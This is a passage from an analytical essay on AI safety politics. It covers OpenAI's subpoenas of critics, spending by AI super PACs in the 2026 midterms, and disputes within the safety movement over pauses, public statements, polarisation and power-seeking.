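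The order also called for a legislative proposal that would not preempt state child-safety laws. If Congress passed preemption on those terms, child-safety groups would keep the laws they care about most and have less reason to fight for other groups' laws. Opponents of state regulation can therefore weaken the alliance by exempting the laws that matter most to its most popular members, one group at a time.

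### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, and it suspected that he was behind some of its critics. It subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Encode was campaigning for SB 53 when OpenAI served two subpoenas on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, one for Encode and one for him personally (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025).

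Another subpoena went to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that a roommate told Johnston a man was at their door with legal papers. Johnston had organised an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, about OpenAI's plan to become a more ordinary company. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk was funding the group, he would have answered that he wished Musk were.

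OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. A company in a lawsuit is entitled to look for evidence that its opponent is paying its critics, but a list of donors would have been enough to check this, and OpenAI asked The Midas Project for far more. The post *OpenAI #15* argues that the lawsuit was a pretext for attacking supporters of SB 53. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits Johnston's, that OpenAI was worried about the regulators reviewing its new corporate structure.

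Even a subpoena that yields nothing useful can harm a very small group. Johnston said insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the case, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

The subpoenas' effect on solidarity among the nonprofits is harder to judge. A common opponent gave them a reason to defend each other, and several told similar stories to the press. However, a demand for all communications with other advocacy groups also makes cooperation riskier. An organiser who expects a company's lawyers to read an email about strategy may not send it, or may leave out the groups most likely to be sued. Encode and The Midas Project both supported SB 53, but they were on the same side before the subpoenas arrived, so their later cooperation is not evidence that OpenAI brought them together.

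### Opposing campaigns in the 2026 midterms

When Leading the Future started in August 2025, it copied a method the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. A super PAC collects a very large sum, spends some of it to defeat a few politicians who want regulation, and hopes this discourages the others from supporting it. The groups that opposed Leading the Future in the midterms had two different strategies.

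Public First started a few months later to support candidates in both parties who wanted stronger rules. It had one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its leaders wanted both parties to support AI safety, so that a change of majority would not undo it.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attacked candidates. Gage calls them AI populists because they think the main problem is who controls AI. They want to make the industry's money a political liability, and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

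| | Main sources of money | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic researchers and others | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
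| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All of their targets lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a network that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

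Those other donors are a weak point because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), which generally does not have to publish its donors' names. A super PAC that receives money from such a group has to name the group but not the group's donors. Critics call this dark money, and Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that watchdogs had raised the concern about the AI industry's election spending in general. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it. The criticism is more awkward for Public First than for its opponents because Public First wants the law to make AI companies more open about what they do.

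### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

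Leading the Future's victory was odd because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation. But the attack on Bores may have been meant to deter other politicians. A state legislator thinking about sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act would notice that the act's co-author had faced $8 million in hostile spending, and Lasher's views on AI would do little to reassure them.

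Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future in this primary, but its ally Bores still lost. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. The heavy spending could even have hurt Bores by making him look like one AI company's candidate.

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Voters had grown angrier about data centres and jobs, and observers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed. On election day voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

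### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI-related election spending range from about $50 million to $250 million. Most are compatible because they cover different groups, dates and kinds of race. The largest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The Leading the Future and Public First networks, primaries only (Sledge) |
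| $55.5 million | AI-focused groups in federal races up to mid-August (Arizona Capitol Times) |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' reported spending for or against federal candidates, including the populist groups, up to 6 November (Gage) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign (Stan) |
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI groups together (White) |

White puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This matches the $79 million above but doesn't independently confirm it, because both that figure and the August figure come from White's tracker. The $72.3 million comes from Transformer's separate tracker. The two trackers may classify some groups differently, and recent spending can take time to appear in federal records. In South Carolina, for example, Gage found $3.2 million on record for one candidate but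 $4.8 million in press reports.

The industry side spent $27.9 million of the $72.3 million. Leading the Future therefore spent less on federal candidates than its opponents did, even though it started with about $100 million. It had just over $20 million left at the end, and its spending on candidates explains only part of the drop. The rest may have gone to state races, general advertising and running costs, or may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid.

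None of these figures supports the claim that AI companies alone spent hundreds of millions on the midterms. By August, AI-focused groups on both sides had raised only $107 million between them. State races would add to the total, but probably not that much.

### Money in a Democratic wave

Leading the Future lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together attacked in the general election lost. The press reported this as eleven out of eleven, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups attacked him.

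Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. Suppose each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing even without the populist groups' efforts. If the races were independent, all nine would lose 13% of the time. In a wave, whatever hurts one Republican hurts the others too, so the chance of all nine losing is higher. If each had a 90% chance of losing, all nine would lose at least 39% of the time.

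Public First's results are more informative because it supported both parties. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, where Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress. Of the Republicans it backed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, while those in Alabama, Florida and two Texas districts lost. If the money had been decisive, the Republicans should have done about as well as the Democrats, so party clearly mattered more. In the Florida race, Leading the Future had backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, so the industry's side beat the safety side there, helped by the Democratic wave.

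The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a sitting Democrat in Los Angeles, so a Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. His race is the best evidence that attacks over AI money can work, but it is only one race.

Success rates can mislead even without a wave election. White found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A fairer test of the AI groups would compare each candidate's share of the vote with forecasts made before the spending began, or with results in similar districts where nobody spent money on AI. Researchers could also ask voters whether they had seen the advertisements.

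### What happens to the allies after a victory

A common opponent helped these groups work in the same direction. Guardrails Alliance attacked two of the three candidates whom Leading the Future backed unsuccessfully in competitive races. None of the ten candidates the populists targeted was on Gage's list of candidates backed by Public First. Whether or not anyone planned this, the populists and Public First avoided wasting money on fighting each other.

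Their messages still conflict. If Guardrails Alliance convinces voters that politicians shouldn't take AI money, those voters may not distinguish between OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive. A Republican who accepted Public First's help in 2026 would be an obvious target in 2028. Public First also needs Republicans to support regulation, while the populists want regulation to be a reason to vote Democratic. Groups that want both parties' votes for a treaty or a licensing law have to worry about this polarisation, even when it helps them win seats.

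Zald and McCarthy's theory implies that the alliance should weaken as the threat recedes. The Senate vote in July 2025 might have tested this, because the opponents of preemption won easily. Two months later, Common Sense Media, parents' groups and several unions were supporting SB 53 alongside AI safety groups. Some of them had also backed SB 1047 before the fight over preemption began, so they shared more than opposition to preemption. But the threat never really went away, and it remains after the midterms. Leading the Future says it is committed for several elections and will return in 2028.

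A compromise in Congress would strain the coalition defending state AI laws more than another attack on those laws would. Anthropic said in both 2024 and 2025 that federal rules would be better in principle than state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation has set out what it thinks a federal law needs, including outside verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. If Congress offered all of that in return for overriding state AI laws, many AI safety groups would be tempted, because catastrophic risks do not stop at state borders. State attorneys general would lose powers they had fought to keep, and unions could lose state laws on AI at work. Industry lobbyists might think the deal worth accepting new rules for, since it would divide the coalition that beat them 99 to 1.

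## Disputes over a pause, AI companies and public messages

Groups that fought preemption together still disagree about whether anyone should be building frontier AI. More money would not end that dispute, because a successful campaign for a pause would stop Anthropic's main work. Other disputes are about methods, such as what to tell the public and which politicians to work with.

### Does cooperation give AI companies cover?

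Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks safety groups make AI companies look responsible by working with them. A company with respected safety researchers can recruit more easily and argue that it does not need strict rules. Elmore also doubts that people can change a company from inside, because they want to keep their jobs and friends and can always find a reason to stay. She expects technical safety work to achieve little until a regulator has stopped development. She thinks a campaign that fails to win a pause may still make milder laws easier to pass.

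ChatGPT's history gives this argument some support. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how safety researchers helped create it. Researchers who wanted AI to do what people intend developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This also made models much more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times as large. The WebGPT project taught a model to look things up online, and some of its researchers hoped this would make models more honest. ChatGPT grew out of this work, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

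A common defence is that somebody else would have built it anyway. Ngo replies that the most likely rivals were also researchers who said they were motivated by safety and used the same excuse. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He has also argued that early progress uses up the easy improvements, which makes later progress less sudden. Ngo objects that people can use this argument to justify speeding up almost any part of AI research.

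Ngo is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He mainly complains that the field was too afraid of offending powerful people to discuss it honestly. He includes himself, since he once downvoted a critical forum post, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI.

The field may since have become more dependent on one company. The LessWrong post *Have we already lost?* claims that the safety community has concentrated its investment in Anthropic, and that by 2024 the company already employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation. The claim about talent depends heavily on who counts as skilled, since McAleese's count, which weights everyone equally, gives Anthropic only 40 of 604 technical staff.

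### The case for a careful developer

People can defend Anthropic's approach without opposing a pause. One reader of an essay by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to try to coordinate globally and researchers to prepare in case that failed. The reader argued that, in the meantime, a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone, because less careful rivals would benefit, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic, and the world would lose a developer willing to test expensive safeguards.

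Dario Amodei adds a geopolitical reason. He argued in an essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Amodei included his own company in his call. In December he said that the United States should pause only if China does too. He thought the chances were "very low" but that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

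Protesters outside Anthropic's office in March wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did, according to Transformer. Campaigners and companies could therefore both support an agreed halt, but they disagree about what to do until there is one. A company can promise to stop if China stops without having to change anything for now. EconoTimes asked in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether the companies' new stance was a safety measure or a strategic retreat. Companies that are ahead could benefit from a slowdown that kept their rivals behind them.

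It is uncertain whether China would agree to restrain its own AI industry. One of Tegmark's readers pointed out that when China banned for-profit tutoring in 2021, the number of private tutoring firms and their revenue fell by about 80%, even though families were competing fiercely for education. This suggests that the Chinese government could enforce a halt if it agreed to one.

The two sides would have to measure how much a careful developer reduces risk and how much refusing to cooperate with it raises the chance of a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would remove the risk of catastrophe, and that without one the risk is 30%, or 25% if a careful developer is at the frontier. If the chance of a pause is 10% when safety groups cooperate with that developer, the overall risk is 0.9 × 25%, or 22.5%. If refusing to cooperate would put the risk without a pause back at 30%,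 campaigners would have to raise the chance of a pause to 25% to do equally well, since 0.75 × 30% is also 22.5%. If the careful developer reduced the risk only to 29%, a 13% chance of a pause would be enough.

Elmore and Anthropic's defenders disagree about how much a careful developer helps and about how much cooperation reduces the chance of a pause, and neither side has a good estimate of either effect.

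### What the 2023 and 2025 statements asked for

Campaigners have to decide how much to ask for in a public statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

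The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence 2023 statement. It did not ask for any particular law or action, so they could sign it and keep training larger models. The 2025 statement asked governments to forbid something that many leading companies openly wanted to build. Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he invited the heads of all the American frontier companies to sign it, and none did.

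The 2025 statement still attracted very different people. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute now counts 134,015 signatures.

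Some of those who did not sign had practical objections. An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark thought that "superintelligence" had no agreed definition and that nobody could separate work on it from other AI research. The employee also expected a ban to drive development into secrecy and make it more dangerous. Someone at another leading company told Tegmark he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark therefore invited employees to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did.

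Tegmark deliberately left the wording loose, because he wants political support first and legal definitions later. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement says "most", so a system might meet Hardin's definition years before the other. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

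Mowshowitz (2025) gives another mild reading in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He signed because he thought people needed to know how many others shared their concern. He argues that if critics are right that superintelligence is not close, any reasonable version of the rule would hardly affect AI companies for several years. A campaigner who wants to halt frontier training now could sign the same statement. This is partly why the coalition is broad, but its members would give a legislator conflicting answers about which training runs to forbid.

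More precise public messages also have drawbacks. Mowshowitz thought the March 2023 pause letter was deeply flawed and refused to sign it, but he was at first glad that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. In his view, the letter weakened the one-sentence statement that followed, and critics have used it ever since to mock people who worry about AI, most of whom never wanted that pause.

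Tegmark welcomed how the 2025 statement divided the field. He describes one camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and another that does not want to race at all. Some readers agreed that a vague alliance had hidden an important disagreement. Others feared the labels would turn people with mixed views into opponents. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls the framing counterproductive. Someone at Anthropic who takes the company's own pessimistic scenario seriously could reasonably sign the statement and keep working there.

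### Extinction or present harms

Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws resources away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until researchers have dealt with speculative future risks. Another objection concerns what safety researchers count as a failure, which is usually a system doing something its designers did not intend. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that automated social services and hiring can harm marginalised groups while working exactly as designed. Better control over such a system would not help the people it harms.

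Safety groups find some ethics research too vague to act on. They also fear that if a campaign covers every harm, legislators will deal with the popular ones and drop extinction. In a 2025 poll quoted by Transformer, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which partly supports this fear. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First concludes instead that extinction will get onto the agenda only as part of a larger movement. ControlAI's experience is a partial answer to both. According to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, British lawmakers backed its campaign on extinction after some people had advised it to talk about "current issues" instead.

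*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the division is arbitrary, and that bias, misinformation and privacy belong in AI safety because they all involve harm from AI. On this view, people should judge each project on its merits. This would end the dispute over the word "safety", but a funder with one grant would still have to choose between a study of biased hiring and a study of deceptive models.

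The two groups have cooperated on measures that served both, such as opposing preemption. Their research also overlaps. Ethics researchers want people to be able to see why a system made a decision about them, and safety researchers study the internals of models to find hidden goals. Both need ways for people to supervise systems too complex to check by hand.

### The cost of keeping a broad alliance

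In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a version of the deal that could divide the opponents of preemption. Their draft Great American AI Act would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

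Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption. According to *The Flood*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, the advertisements did not discuss what the draft would do for safety. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks the groups were partly protecting their alliance with unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models. He worries that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the alliance on other issues will now keep quiet.

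The groups' best defence is that public concern is growing, so a later bill should offer more. Leicht accepts that this is a reasonable bet and that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway. But if dangerous AI arrives in two or three years, a better law passed in four years would be too late.

### Does partisan support harm a popular cause?

Many funders fear that if one party adopts AI safety, the other will oppose it. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that this does not happen when a cause is already popular. Donald Trump backed down over tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser border. When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked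 him but agreed with him.

These examples show that partisan criticism can work, but they are a poor match for a pause. In the tariff and Minneapolis cases, critics wanted a president to stop doing something unpopular. A pause would require Trump to start doing something he thought bad for the stock market, which Lovely admits would be exceedingly difficult. A lasting law would also need 60 votes in the Senate, so even one that was popular with voters could fail if one party's senators refused to support it. The comments on Sanders show only that some people on the right shared his view, and people who changed their minds because of him may not have posted anything.

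Climate change is the usual counterexample. One of Tegmark's readers argued that Americans grew more doubtful about human-caused warming as the evidence for it increased, because their opinions had become part of their political identity. Another replied that most other countries avoided this polarisation and that it had done little to prevent action. Since most leading AI companies are American, the American experience is probably more relevant.

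The 2026 election does not settle the argument, because a Democratic wave affected the results. A better test would be to follow the same voters over time and check whether Republicans' support for a ban on superintelligence fell after they learned that Sanders was behind it. Researchers could also track how many Republican legislators sponsored such bills, since legislators may react to party labels more than voters do.

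Funders can support several groups with different political leanings, rather than a single partisan or neutral one. Lovely wants more money for right-wing groups too, and doubts that many would refuse it because the donor also funds the left. Leicht thinks some candidates would care where a donor came from, so he wants separate organisations for different political camps. He also expects concentrated spending to attract opponents, who can often offset it with much less money. Separate groups would sometimes attack each other, but a Republican senator could support rules for frontier AI without joining a Democratic campaign.

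### Seeking influence or legitimacy

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and prefer to give jobs and grants to people who share their worries. This doesn't make them selfish, and Ngo accepts that nobody can achieve much without some power. But outsiders cannot easily check people's motives, so they resist attempts to gain power even when the stated reasons are good. Ngo's examples of this resistance include attacks on billionaire funding, and a movement to speed up AI and defend openly released models.

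Ngo expected the problem to get worse as more people realised how much power AI could bring, because people who are much better at winning power struggles would join in. He recommended work that outsiders could see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing anyone from using AI to gain too much power. He also wanted the field to value competent decision-makers even if they were not yet worried about AI. He warned that people who think it is their job to ensure a good outcome will try to control others and provoke more resistance.

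Will Aldred, an early commenter, replied that the field should also get better at winning power struggles, even though this would be less cooperative. Lukas Gloor doubted that someone who still dismissed AI risk was likely to be competent. Ngo answered that people who are good at taking abstract ideas seriously are often not good at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations.

A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* found its facts sound but its advice of little use. The reviewer thought that any prominent issue in the United States becomes polarised, so campaigners have to accept some polarisation to get enough attention to pass a law. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to Ngo's more recent essay on ChatGPT, also argues that he expects too much from better norms. It proposes that researchers keep their own intellectual standards while other people work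 with politicians, insurers and investors, and argues that even a flawed regulator has more effect than a polite blog post.

Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI when he wrote the 2024 essay, and a less influential safety movement might have suited his employer. He also acknowledged that AI companies seek power too. A more basic problem with his argument is that companies would fight an expensive regulation whoever proposed it, so the resistance he lists is not all a reaction to the field's methods. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing people the same bill with different sponsors, such as a billionaire's foundation, a union or a group of local parents.

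The field has since followed parts of both Ngo's and Aldred's advice. ControlAI and PauseAI appeal openly to lawmakers and the public, while Public First spends millions on elections. Leading the Future's spending fits Ngo's prediction that stronger opponents would arrive, but such opponents might have appeared anyway once states began to regulate AI.

### Whether pause campaigners help moderate groups

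Pause campaigners sometimes argue that their demands make milder rules look reasonable. The radical flank experiments provide little evidence of this effect for peaceful groups such as PauseAI. The evidence from the 2023 statements is ambiguous. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter harmed the moderate statement, but three company heads signed that statement only two months after the letter, and the contrast between the two may have encouraged them.

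Researchers have found that public feeling about AI is mostly negative. In an NBC News poll quoted by Transformer, AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than the immigration agency ICE. Journalists estimated that the March rally outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. No published study seems to have measured whether protests against AI change support for moderate safety groups or for regulation.

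Violence could make any effect harder to predict. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, while some people on social media celebrated it. The public may not distinguish a peaceful group from a violent person who used its chat server.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

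| Dispute | Evidence that would help | Disagreement that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or careful building | How much a careful developer reduces risk, and whether cooperation with it makes a pause less likely | How much risk is acceptable in return for AI's benefits |
| Broad or precise statements | How many signatories of a vague statement later back a specific law | Whether it is fair to gather signatures from people who understand the words differently |
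| Extinction or present harms | Whether attention to one reduces money for the other | How to weigh people suffering now against a smaller chance of a far larger loss |
| Partisan or bipartisan support | How each party's voters and legislators react to the other's support | Very little |
| Influence or legitimacy | Whether the same proposal meets more resistance when safety groups make it | Whether a small group may act for everyone without being asked |

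Two people can agree that advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about building it. One may support building it because it could cure diseases, while the other may think that no company has the right to impose that risk without people's consent.

There is a similar disagreement over the 2025 statement's demand for public support. A reader who had signed the 2023 sentence told Tegmark they would happily have signed only the part about safety. They objected to giving the public a veto, because many people had once opposed smallpox vaccination and seat belts. Another reader replied that humanity should have some say in whether superintelligence exists, even if it is safe.

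Stop AI wants nobody ever to build superintelligence, while PauseAI would allow it once it was safe. They can leave this difference of principle unresolved for now because both want the same moratorium. The dispute over Anthropic is more urgent. Years of evidence about how much a careful developer helps would be useful, but the companies may build the systems that the campaigners want to stop before anyone has that evidence.
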